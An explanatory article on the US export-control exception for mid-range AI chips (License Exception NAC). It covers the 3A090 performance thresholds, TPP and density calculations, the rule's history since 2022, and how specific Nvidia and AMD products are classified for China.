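# The US notification tier for mid-range AI chips: License Exception NAC

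## What is the notification tier, and which rules does it belong to?

License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) is a US export rule for AI chips in the middle of the performance range. It lets a company ship these chips to China without a license if the company first notifies the US government and the government does not require a license within 25 days. The most powerful data-center chips need a license, while chips below the middle range can generally ship without a license or notice. NAC took effect on November 17, 2023. It appears in title 15 (commerce and foreign trade) of the Code of Federal Regulations, as section 740.8.

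### The agency, the regulations and the control list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on commercial goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its stated mission includes both an effective system of export controls and continued American leadership in strategic technology (BIS, 2026). Those aims conflict whenever a US company wants to sell a good chip to a Chinese customer, because the sale helps fund the next design but the chip may end up in a military laboratory.

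BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The EAR restrict certain countries and companies from obtaining advanced semiconductors and related technology, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The restrictions cover both exports, which are shipments out of the United States, and reexports, which are shipments of the same item from one foreign country to another. A distributor in Taiwan that sends an American graphics card on to Shanghai is reexporting it, and generally needs the same kind of authorization as a seller in California.

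To find out which controls apply, the exporter first has to classify the item. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN for AI chips is 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods, and the last three digits identify the entry. Lowercase letters after the number mark paragraphs within the entry. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful AI chips, and 3A090.b covers the less powerful ones.

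This two-paragraph arrangement dates from October 2023, when BIS (2023) revised the controls on AI chips that it had first imposed a year earlier. The 2022 version of 3A090 had four sub-paragraphs. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations.

Most customers buy the chip inside a graphics card or server, which can have its own classification. The same 2023 rule therefore added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine other ECCNs, for products that reach the performance levels of the AI chip entries. Computers that contain the chips also have a dedicated entry, 4A090. NAC extends to all of these, so "chip" in what follows can also mean a card, server or other product that contains one.

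### Licenses and license exceptions

A license is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies, naming the item, the buyer and the intended use, and officials grant or refuse the application under BIS's published review policy. For AI chips bound for China, the general policy in the October 2023 rule was a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS normally refuses the application.

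BIS's *License exceptions*, a guidance page for exporters, defines a license exception as an authorization in part 740 of the EAR to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a license. Ordinarily, the exporter decides for itself that it meets the conditions and ships without an official reviewing the transaction first.

Most of these exceptions cannot be used for advanced chips. Exporters may use only the few listed in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii), which include NAC, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

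NAC is unusual among license exceptions because the exporter cannot decide alone that a sale meets the conditions. It must first give BIS 25 days to respond, and BIS may answer that the sale needs a license. The exporter files the notice on the license application form, and BIS's guidance page describes notifications as "approved", a word used for applications. NAC is legally an exception, but its procedure is somewhere between that of an exception and that of a license. How close it comes to a license depends on how often BIS refuses, and on what grounds.

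BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* generally bars an exporter from using NAC, even after notifying BIS, when a separate part of the EAR requires a license because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the item. For example, if a Chinese company is on BIS's Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to special license requirements, an exporter needs whatever license the listing requires to send that company a mid-range chip.

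### Measuring a chip

The classification depends mainly on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do at its peak. Chips compute with numbers of different lengths, counted in bits, and they usually run faster on shorter ones, so a speed in operations per second means little without the length. TPP combines the two:

$$\text{TPP} = \max_{b}\,\left(\text{TOPS}_b \times b\right)$$

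Here $b$ is the bit length of the operation and $\text{TOPS}_b$ is the chip's peak speed at that length, in trillions of operations per second. The exporter calculates the product for every bit length the chip supports and uses the highest. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of AI arithmetic, counts as two operations.

Performance density relates that figure to the size of the silicon:

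$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}$$

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The "applicable" area includes logic dies made with three-dimensional transistors, but not separate memory dies in the same package.

A hypothetical data-center chip has 800 mm² of applicable die area and performs 200 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 500 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each rate, in trillions, by its bit length gives 200 × 16 = 3,200 and 500 × 8 = 4,000. The TPP is the higher product, 4,000, and the performance density is 4,000 / 800 = 5. Under the October 2023 thresholds, the chip belongs in 3A090.b.

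If the maker gets the same speed out of half the silicon, the TPP is still 4,000 but the density doubles to 10, so the chip moves up to 3A090.a even though it computes no faster. Density matters because a customer can link many small, dense chips into one large machine, and a limit on the speed of each chip would do little to prevent that.

BIS has since begun to apply TPP to whole buildings. Its rule of November 19, 2026 sets a TPP threshold of 12,000,000 for foreign data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Three thousand of the invented chips would have exactly that total TPP.

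### Three outcomes for a chip bound for China

The two numbers do not settle everything. It also matters whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centers, which is a question about brochures and data sheets as much as about circuits. Putting the criteria together, the October 2023 rule led to one of three results:

| Chip | What the exporter needs | BIS's part before shipment |
|---|---|---|
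| In 3A090.a, and designed or marketed for data centers | A license | Decides on the application, normally by refusing |
| In 3A090.b; or in 3A090.a, but not designed or marketed for data centers | A notice under NAC | Has 25 days to say whether a license is required |
| In neither paragraph | Neither license nor notice, as a rule | None |

The middle row is the notification band, and the invented chip belongs there. The same chip on 400 mm² of silicon would be in the top row, and a version with a fifth of the speed, and so a TPP of 800, would be in the bottom row. The band also includes chips that are powerful enough for 3A090.a but that the maker sells for some other purpose, such as video games. "Mid-range" is therefore only roughly accurate, because only how they are marketed keeps these chips out of the top row.

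"As a rule" in the bottom row is there because the controls on particular buyers and uses apply to weak chips too.

The EAR define destinations by country group, though China is the main case. Country Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. China, which includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, is in all three. The chip rules name Macau separately and treat it like a D:5 country.

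The exporter, or the reexporter if the chip is already abroad, must notify BIS. Under the November 2024 text, the notice is due at least 25 calendar days before a shipment to Macau or a D:5 country, or to a buyer anywhere in the world whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in one of those places. The notice lists the item, the end user, the quantity, the dollar value, and the chip's TPP and performance density, and includes a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designs and markets the chip. One notice is enough for repeated shipments of the same item to the same end user, as long as they stay within the stated totals. A sister exception, License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers the same chips for a set of other destinations and requires no notice.

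### Is NAC in force?

Probably yes, though the exact wording may be new. The doubt comes from two later rules that touched the same part of the EAR.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule created new license exceptions and amended existing ones, including NAC and ACA. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists changes to NAC's notification process and a much wider set of destinations for ACA. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But it left the rule's text in the regulations, and for the next year and a half exporters had to work out which parts still applied.

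On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that it was still enforcing the November 2023 license requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever those companies operate. It said exporters should keep applying for licenses unless one of the few exceptions listed in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii), which include NAC, is available. In August 2026, BIS's guidance page for exporters still had instructions for filing a NAC notice.

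BIS's rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while BIS collects comments. It amends part 740, among other parts, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Its summary describes new controls on foreign data centers, license requirements for five more countries and stricter presumptions for chip factories, and does not mention abolishing NAC. Morrison Foerster reports that the rescission removes a number of license exceptions along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

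NAC is fourteen months older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the end of that rule is not in itself a reason to remove NAC. NAC's wording has probably changed, though, because the AI Diffusion Rule had altered its notification process, and BIS may have restored the earlier version or written a new one. Exporters planning a shipment should therefore use section 740.8 as amended on November 19, not an earlier copy.

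### Information or delay

From the procedure alone, one could argue either that advance notice informs officials or that it only slows shipments. BIS receives the notice while the exporter still has the chip, so officials can act on what they learn. But the notice also delays every sale in the band, including those BIS has no reason to question.

On December 29, 2023, within weeks of the rule's taking effect, BIS issued answers to common questions. *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* (McClafferty and Mince, 2024) describes those answers and concludes that companies could not assume routine clearance at the end of the 25-day wait. If BIS examines each sale and refuses some, the tier is partly a licensing system with a short deadline, and BIS uses the information in the notice to make its decision. If BIS lets nearly everything through, the case for the tier depends on what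 officials learn from the notices that they could not have learned otherwise.

That second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because exporters already report their shipments to the government electronically, usually shortly before departure. A NAC notice adds several weeks of warning, the chip's technical figures and evidence of how the maker markets it. These additions help if officials act on them, for instance by stopping a sale to a suspicious buyer or noticing that a new product sits just inside a threshold. If companies stop selling chips in the band, they will file no notices and the government will gain very little.

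Public evidence on all this is limited, partly because the law restricts what BIS can release. When a commenter asked for full statistics on licensing under the 2022 controls, including pending and refused applications, BIS replied that a statute requires it to withhold certain categories of information unless release is in the national interest, with limited exceptions for congressional committees. Notices that exporters file on the license application form very likely get the same protection. Outsiders therefore have to judge the tier mostly from the text of the rules, chip makers' disclosures about their sales, and occasional official statements.

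## Why did the United States add notification between licensing and free export?

The notification tier grew out of a gap in BIS's first rule on AI chips, the October 7, 2022 rule, which set a single threshold. Chips above it needed a license for China, which BIS would normally refuse, while chips below it could generally ship without one. Within weeks Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was selling a chip just below the threshold with very little loss of performance.

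### The 2022 line and how Nvidia got under it

The original text of 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The first was a performance score of 4,800 on the measure BIS later renamed TPP. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers would score exactly 4,800. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. This counted traffic in both directions but not the chip's links to its volatile memory.

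Regulators included the interconnect test because of how companies train large AI models. One chip would take far too long, so engineers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle. A chip with very fast links is therefore probably meant for a data center, while a chip with fast arithmetic and slow links may well be a graphics card for gamers. The trade article *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022) attributes much the same explanation to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

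Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that BIS had limited the controls to the items of greatest concern to disturb trade as little as possible. In the same briefing, she endorsed a new policy of keeping as large a technological lead over China as the United States could. It is hard to achieve both goals with a single threshold, and BIS may have suspected this, because it asked the public in the rule itself whether a broader control was warranted.

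Nvidia had a strong reason to design a chip that fell below the threshold. In August 2022, after an initial government restriction, the company disclosed that about $400 million in quarterly sales to China was at risk, Fortune (2023) reported. Its A100 chip had an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, right at the threshold. The A800, a version for Chinese customers, ran at 400. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a story that The Express Tribune carried, that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The programming claim mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600.

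The H800 did the same for the newer H100. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used it, as Nvidia confirmed to the press. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* put its interconnect at around 300 gigabytes per second, but engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who worked with the chip, later gave the cut as 900 to 400 in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Either figure is well under the line. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) noted that these China-only chips kept their peak processing performance. (The H800 did lose speed on 64-bit numbers, according to the DeepSeek engineers, but that matters more for scientific simulation than for training AI.)

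### "Nearly comparable"

A year later BIS concluded that certain chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It published no measurements, saying only that it had drawn on open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community.

The best public evidence came afterwards, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and how its engineers coped with the slower links. They gave each server of eight chips eight fast network cards, so that fast connections between servers would partly make up for the slower links inside each one. During training they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations across chips and needs constant communication. They also scheduled the work so that chips computed on one batch of data while exchanging results from another.

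The engineers also designed the model around the hardware. V3 sends each token, or fragment of text, to eight of its 256 sub-networks, called experts, plus one expert that all tokens share. With the 256 spread over eight servers, a token might have to cross the slow network between servers eight times. They limited this to four crossings by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers. Faster links inside each server then carried the token to its experts there.

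The workaround tied up as many as 20 of each H800's processing units with communication during training, when they could have been computing, and the software took a lot of skilled work. A less capable team would probably have lost more performance. Still, a good team could overcome the cut in interconnect speed through engineering, which supports BIS's judgment.

BIS therefore dropped the interconnect test, according to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023). (BIS wrote in one reply to commenters that it had kept the parameter, but the new control text does not contain it.) The performance threshold of 4,800 stayed, and any data-center chip that reached it now needed a license regardless of its interconnect speed, including the A800 and H800. The research firm Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a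 Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" and reported that the rule also caught Intel's Gaudi2 and cut short AMD's consideration of China versions of its own chips.

### Why not license everything?

Removing the interconnect test closed the gap, but the test had also kept gaming hardware out of the controls. Without it, a graphics card with enough arithmetic speed would be controlled under the same paragraph as a data-center chip, and BIS would normally refuse to license it for China. BIS had reasons to avoid this. It told commenters that it aimed to restrict trade where security required "while not impairing trade for civil applications", and it accepted that its controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening.

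Weaker data-center chips posed a different problem. BIS used the new density measure to extend control to some chips below 4,800, writing that they could still train large-scale AI systems in the hands of "a sufficiently well-resourced actor". By that reasoning, the danger depends partly on who is buying and how many, which no threshold for a single chip can measure. If a hospital ordered twenty such chips and a cloud company ordered fifty thousand, a presumption of denial would block both orders and free export would allow both, but an official who sees the buyer and the quantity could tell them apart. This is the best argument for what BIS called its "tiered approach".

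The official labels for the middle tier don't help much in understanding it, because each fits only some of the chips. BIS headed its explanation of NAC as an exception for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). That describes the gaming cards but not the chips in 3A090.b, which BIS itself described a few lines later as designed or marketed for data centers. Albanese (2023), in *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088*, called the whole band "less powerful". That fits the data-center chips but not the gaming cards, which are in the band because they reach 4,800.

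The two groups have little in common apart from the procedure, and a reviewer presumably has to check different things for each. A buyer of gaming cards might put thousands of them in a data center, so the reviewer has to judge whether the stated use is believable. A 3A090.b chip is already known to be going into a data center, and the reviewer needs to find out who owns that data center and how big it is.

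BIS was not sure it had drawn the lines correctly. It asked the public how to define chips "not designed or marketed" for data centers more precisely, and how to cover only chips that raise real concerns about large-scale training. It also floated a technical alternative that could exempt some chips from control altogether. This alternative would again limit interconnect speed, but to a far lower level and only for connections outside a closed set of chips. A maker might sell a set of, for example, up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with each other but at no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside the set, in at least one direction.

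### One procedure, two purposes

BIS gave two reasons for requiring notice. According to the rule, the notice lets BIS and its partner agencies evaluate the national security risk that these chips pose. BIS gave the second reason in a memo by Albanese, which it sent to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that must approve new federal paperwork. According to the memo, NAC would help avoid burdening exporters unnecessarily. The memo also calls NAC "a prior notification and approval process", which makes it sound more like licensing.

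Exporters save little time on the form itself. BIS estimated that its general application form takes 29.4 minutes, while its forecast for NAC, 950 hours for 3,000 notices a year, works out at 19 minutes each. NAC's advantages over a license are a 25-day limit and no presumption that BIS will refuse. But NAC was a new restriction for companies selling the weaker data-center chips or gaming cards with slow links. Before November 2023, those chips fell below the performance threshold, and the slow links kept the cards outside the rule.

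The procedure also doesn't match its stated purpose. BIS wrote about the risk posed by the chips, but an exporter has to file for each end user and give quantities. If only the chips mattered, one technical review per product would be enough. The procedure makes more sense as a check on buyers, which is also how the government had used its closest precedent.

### The computer notices of 1998

In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licenses for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian users. Exporters could ship mid-range machines, those rated from 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), to 50 countries including China, Russia and India if they themselves judged the buyer to be civilian. In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a license, and Congress responded by requiring advance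 notice.

The resulting procedure, set out in the Federal Register (1998), looks very much like an early NAC. Exporters filled in the license application form but marked it "Other". The Commerce Department forwarded the notice within 24 hours to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Any of them could object in writing within ten days, a limit Congress had set in the statute (GovInfo). If nobody objected, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day. An objection turned the notice into a license application. NAC uses the same kind of form, a similar interagency review and the same status-tracking system, STELA, but allows 25 days.

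Unlike NAC, the 1998 procedure has a public record. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) reports 938 notices in a little over 13 months. Officials cleared 828, or 88 percent, returned nine as incomplete, and objected to the other 101. Commerce later approved only 16 of the sales that drew objections. It denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked them.

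The review seems to have brought out information that exporters lacked. Commerce raised only three objections, while the arms control agency raised 59 and Defense raised 55 (some sales drew more than one). Twenty-nine of the arms control agency's objections concerned Chinese telecommunications companies that its officials believed had close ties to the military. Nine of the blocked or delayed sales were to buyers who had already received such computers without a license. Four of those nine sales were to buyers in India, where the objections rested on sanctions that followed the nuclear tests of May 1998, so the count slightly overstates how much the review uncovered.

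So one procedure can serve both purposes, at least when officials know things about buyers that sellers do not and let most sales proceed after a short wait. But a notice cannot replace checks after delivery. Congress had required Commerce to make such checks on the computers, and one of them, not a notice, uncovered the possible diversion of two machines to a military user. Commerce had completed only 104 of the 390 checks due for the first year. BIS's 2023 account of NAC includes no comparable program of visits.

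GAO also found that some exporters, after an objection, dropped the application and sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no license. Nvidia later did something similar but more elaborate when it designed the A800 to fall below the 2022 export control limits. The government also raised the MTOPS threshold repeatedly. It moved to raise it to 6,500 in July 1999, and by March 2001 the threshold was 85,000, more than forty times the original. BIS tried to allow for such increases in performance in 2023 by exempting chips that are not for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800. But gaming cards are also getting faster, and each one that reaches 4,800 enters the notification band.

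## Which chips fall into the notification band?

Which tier a chip falls into depends on its TPP, its performance density, and whether its maker designs or markets it for data centers. The first two can be calculated, but the third takes judgment, and for some chips it determines whether the exporter needs a license or needs neither a license nor a notification.

### The numerical tests

BIS set the thresholds in October 2023. A chip meets the parameters of 3A090.a if it has either

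- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It meets those of 3A090.b if it has either

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

No chip with a TPP below 1,600 meets any of these tests. The last test has no upper limit on TPP, so a very powerful chip with a lot of silicon can meet the parameters of both paragraphs. Meeting both doesn't bring a data-center chip into the band, because the exception, as worded in BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, excludes every data-center item that meets the parameters of 3A090.a.

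BIS has amended the entry several times since 2023 but has probably not changed these performance thresholds. BIS (2025) corrected the entry's license requirement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications but did not amend part 774, which contains the control list. In June 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still listed 3A090.a and 3A090.b among the controlled items. The rule of November 19, 2026 amends part 774, but its summary mentions no new performance thresholds.

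### Note 2

Note 2 to 3A090 excludes some chips from the entry. *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, by Duffy, Slack and Coval, explains that a chip is outside the entry, whatever its density, if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker does not design or market it for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 3,120 on 379 mm² of silicon, for a density of 8.2. A data-center chip with those figures would need a license for China, but the RTX 4080 needs neither a license nor a notice under this entry.

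Note 2 stops applying at a TPP of 4,800. At that point the gaming chip meets the first test of 3A090.a on TPP alone, so it would need a license without an exception. But NAC excludes 3A090.a chips only if they are for data centers, so the gaming chip can ship after a notice. It makes some sense to start checking exports at this threshold, because a gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 has about the same peak arithmetic performance as Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,992. Most buyers, though, want the gaming card for games.

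An exporter can work through the tests in this order:

1. Calculate the TPP. If it is below 1,600, the chip is outside 3A090.
2. Ask whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centers. If not, only the TPP matters: below 4,800 the chip is outside 3A090, and at 4,800 or more it is in the notification band.
3. For a data-center chip, check the upper limits. If the TPP is 4,800 or more, or the density is 5.92 or more, the chip needs a license.
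4. For the remaining data-center chips, check the lower density limit. This is 1.6 if the TPP is 2,400 or more, and 3.2 if the TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400. A chip at or above the limit is in the band, and a chip below it is outside 3A090.

A chip outside 3A090 may still need a license under another entry.

### From data sheet to classification

The technical notes to 3A090 base TPP on a chip's speed without "sparsity", a shortcut that lets some chips skip half of the multiplications when the numbers follow a pattern with enough zeros in it. Chip makers often advertise the speed with sparsity, which is twice as high, so using the advertised speed can put a chip in the wrong category. Nvidia advertises 724 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its L40 with sparsity, which would give a TPP of 5,792 and a license requirement. Without sparsity, the speed is 362 trillion and the TPP is 2,896,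 well inside the notification band.

TPP also depends on bit length. The headline figure for the RTX 5090, a newer gaming card, is 3,352 trillion operations per second, but that is with sparsity and on 4-bit numbers. Halving it to remove the effect of sparsity gives 1,676 trillion, and multiplying 1,676 by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 6,704.

Die area is harder to find, because data sheets seldom give it. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) let an exporter without the density figure authorize BIS to get it from the chip's designer, and add that BIS will probably have it already. They also explain how to measure the area:

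- Count the whole logic die, including any memory built into it.
- If the package contains several small dies, or chiplets, leave out those with older, flat transistors.
- If logic dies sit on top of one another, count every level.
- Leave out high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor in many AI chips.

These instructions stop a maker from lowering the density by adding cheap, older silicon. If a package holds 400 mm² of modern logic and 400 mm² of older silicon, the maker cannot divide by 800. It could still add modern silicon that does little arithmetic, but it would have to pay for the extra area.

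The table shows the results of the tests for ten products if sold to China. Speeds are the makers' peak figures without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second.

| Product | Speed × bits = TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Sold for data centers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40 | 362 × 8 = 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | Yes | Notice (3A090.b) |
| Nvidia A30 | 330 × 8 = 2,640 | 826 | 3.2 | Yes | Notice (3A090.b) |
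| Nvidia A40 | 299.3 × 8 = 2,394 | 628 | 3.8 | Yes | Notice (3A090.b) |
| AMD MI210 | 181 × 16 = 2,896 | about 724 | 4.0 | Yes | Notice (3A090.b) |
| Nvidia L4 | 242.5 × 8 = 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | Yes | License (3A090.a) |
| Nvidia L40S | 733 × 8 = 5,864 | 609 | 9.6 | Yes | License (3A090.a) |
| AMD MI250 | 362 × 16 = 5,792 | about 1,448 | 4.0 | Yes | License (3A090.a) |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 = 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | No | Notice (3A090.a) |
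| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 = 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | No | Notice (3A090.a) |
| Nvidia RTX 4080 | 390 × 8 = 3,120 | 379 | 8.2 | No | Neither (Note 2) |

These results come from arithmetic rather than official rulings. BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips because, it said, its review also considers the buyer, the use and the volume. An exporter who wants certainty about the technical part can first ask BIS for a formal classification.

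The die areas for the two AMD products are estimates, but only a large error would change the result. At its TPP, the MI210 stays in the band with any die area between about 490 and 1,810 mm². The MI250 has two dies of the same kind as the MI210's one, so its density is the same. But a package's TPP is the sum over its processing units, which puts the MI250 over 4,800. The MI250 is also one of the chips that meet the parameters of both paragraphs.

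### What the density test does at the edges

The A40 has a TPP of 2,394, just below the 2,400 minimum in the first 3A090.b test, but it meets the second test because its performance density is above 3.2. At the same TPP, it would fall outside the band only if its die area were more than 748 mm² instead of 628 mm².

Dividing a chip's TPP by the density limits gives the die areas at which a data-center chip changes category:

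| TPP | License needed up to | Notice needed up to | Outside 3A090 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 270 mm² | 500 mm² | 500 mm² |
| 2,399 | 405 mm² | 750 mm² | 750 mm² |
| 2,400 | 405 mm² | 1,500 mm² | 1,500 mm² |
| 4,799 | 811 mm² | 2,999 mm² | 2,999 mm² |

A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs twice as much area to escape the band as one with a TPP of 2,399. The machines that print advanced chips can expose only about 858 mm² at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary die. A very large single-die chip can therefore escape with a TPP just under 2,400, but at 2,400 or more, a maker would have to spread the performance over two or more dies to escape.

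The range of possible die sizes is also narrow at the top of the band. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,799 avoids the license requirement only if it has more than 811 mm² of silicon, which is less than 50 mm² below the maximum size of a single die.

So the test rewards a maker for using more silicon than it needs. The L4 has only two-thirds of the L40's TPP, yet it needs a license while the L40 needs a notice. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, objected to this result and asked BIS to open NAC to data-center chips that are in 3A090.a only because of their density. It argued that Note 2 already treats chips with a TPP below 4,800 as less powerful, and it saw no security reason why high density should rule out a notice.

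BIS adopted the density test because a customer could buy many small chips and combine them. The L4 is a good candidate for that because it draws 72 watts, compared with 300 for the L40, and does far more arithmetic per watt. That is a fair reason to control the L4, but a weaker one to exclude it from the notice procedure. Under that procedure the exporter has to give the quantity and BIS can object to a large order, so the industry seems to have had the better argument on this point.

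The rule measures the density of the product as sold, so two products with the same die can have different densities. The L40 and L40S both use the AD102 die and have the same die area, but the L40S has twice the density because Nvidia lets it run AI arithmetic twice as fast.

### The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090

In October 2023 the trade press gave conflicting accounts of whether the RTX 4090 could still be exported to China. Nvidia had told investors that the new rule affected the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, among others, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports*. A week later Nvidia filed a second notice, saying that the government had put the requirements into effect immediately. TechSpot noticed that this notice left out the RTX 4090 and referred to products for data centers, which suggested that the restrictions might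 not cover the card.

The arithmetic explains both lists. The second named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, all data-center chips with a TPP above 4,800. Nvidia dropped the L40, whose TPP is below that level, and the RTX 4090, which is a gaming card. Both belong in the notification band, so the RTX 4090 was still controlled, but under the lighter procedure.

Much of the coverage missed the middle tier. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* cautiously listed the RTX 4090 among the products that needed a license for export to China. Walton, in the magazine *Maximum PC*, wrote that the L4, L40 and RTX 4090 all now needed a license, with a presumption of denial. That was right for the L4 at the time but overstated for the other two, which exporters could ship if they notified BIS and it did not object.

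The rule doesn't classify die designs, and products that use the AD102 die fall into every category: the L40S needs a license, the L40 and RTX 4090 need a notice, and the RTX 5000 Ada, a slower card for professional workstations, needs neither if Note 2 covers it. These differences contradict the explanation in 3DTested's *Nvidia RTX 4090 Subject to China Export Restrictions Starting November 17*, that the RTX 4090 had to face the same restrictions as the L40 and L40S because all three use AD102.

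The RTX 5090 has the same classification as the RTX 4090, by a wider margin. Its TPP is 40 percent above the threshold, and Nvidia sells it for games. (For both cards, Nvidia also made a Chinese version with a TPP just under 4,800.)

### "Designed or marketed for use in a datacenter"

This criterion is broad because it covers chips designed or marketed for data centers. A chip designed for data centers counts even if its maker markets it as something else, and so does a chip that is merely advertised for them. A chip falls under the lighter rules only if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

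The consequences depend on the chip's numbers:

| Chip's numbers | Not for data centers | For data centers |
|---|---|---|
| TPP 4,800 or more | Notice | License |
| TPP 1,600 to below 4,800, density 5.92 or more | Neither | License |
| Other chips that meet 3A090.b | Neither | Notice |

Classification makes the most difference for the RTX 5000 Ada, in the middle row. It has a TPP of about 4,180 and a density of 6.9, so it needs a license if a workstation card counts as a data-center product and ships freely if it doesn't. The notification tier isn't available in either case.

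The data sheet in a notice has to show whether the item is for "datacenter or consumer use", but BIS has said little about how to decide. Workstation cards don't clearly fit either category, because engineers and film studios buy them for desktop computers but companies also put them in servers.

Without a checklist from BIS, a chip's physical design is probably the best evidence of whether it is meant for data centers. The L40 has no fan and relies on a server's airflow, which would make little sense in a desktop card. The RTX 4090 has its own large fans and is too bulky for most dense servers. Contract terms can also help, since Nvidia's license for its GeForce gaming drivers has prohibited most data center use for years. For workstation cards, the maker's product range may settle the question. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000, with a TPP of about 8,000, in Workstation and Server Editions.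 The Server Edition is plainly for data centers and needs a license. The Workstation Edition has a good claim to the notice procedure, as long as Nvidia doesn't advertise it for data centers.

The buyer's use of a card does not change its classification. If a Chinese cloud company fills a hall with RTX 4090s, they are still cards that Nvidia designed and marketed for gamers. BIS can respond by objecting to the notice.

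The rule also does not specify whose marketing counts. A server builder might advertise a rack of gaming cards for AI training against the chip maker's wishes. Classifying every RTX 4090 as a data-center chip because of such an ad would be odd, but the text does not clearly exclude it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to define "datacenter" as a facility giving "shared access to applications and data using a complex network, compute, and storage infrastructure". It wanted to separate the halls where companies train AI models from "edge" equipment, such as a computer in a shop or factory that runs a finished model on site. This would help makers of edge equipment, but it wouldn't solve the workstation problem, because it defines the facility without establishing when a chip is designed for one. The wording is also loose enough to cover an ordinary company's server room. The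 association's other suggestion, a definition with technical limits like the one the EAR use for supercomputers, would probably be easier to apply.

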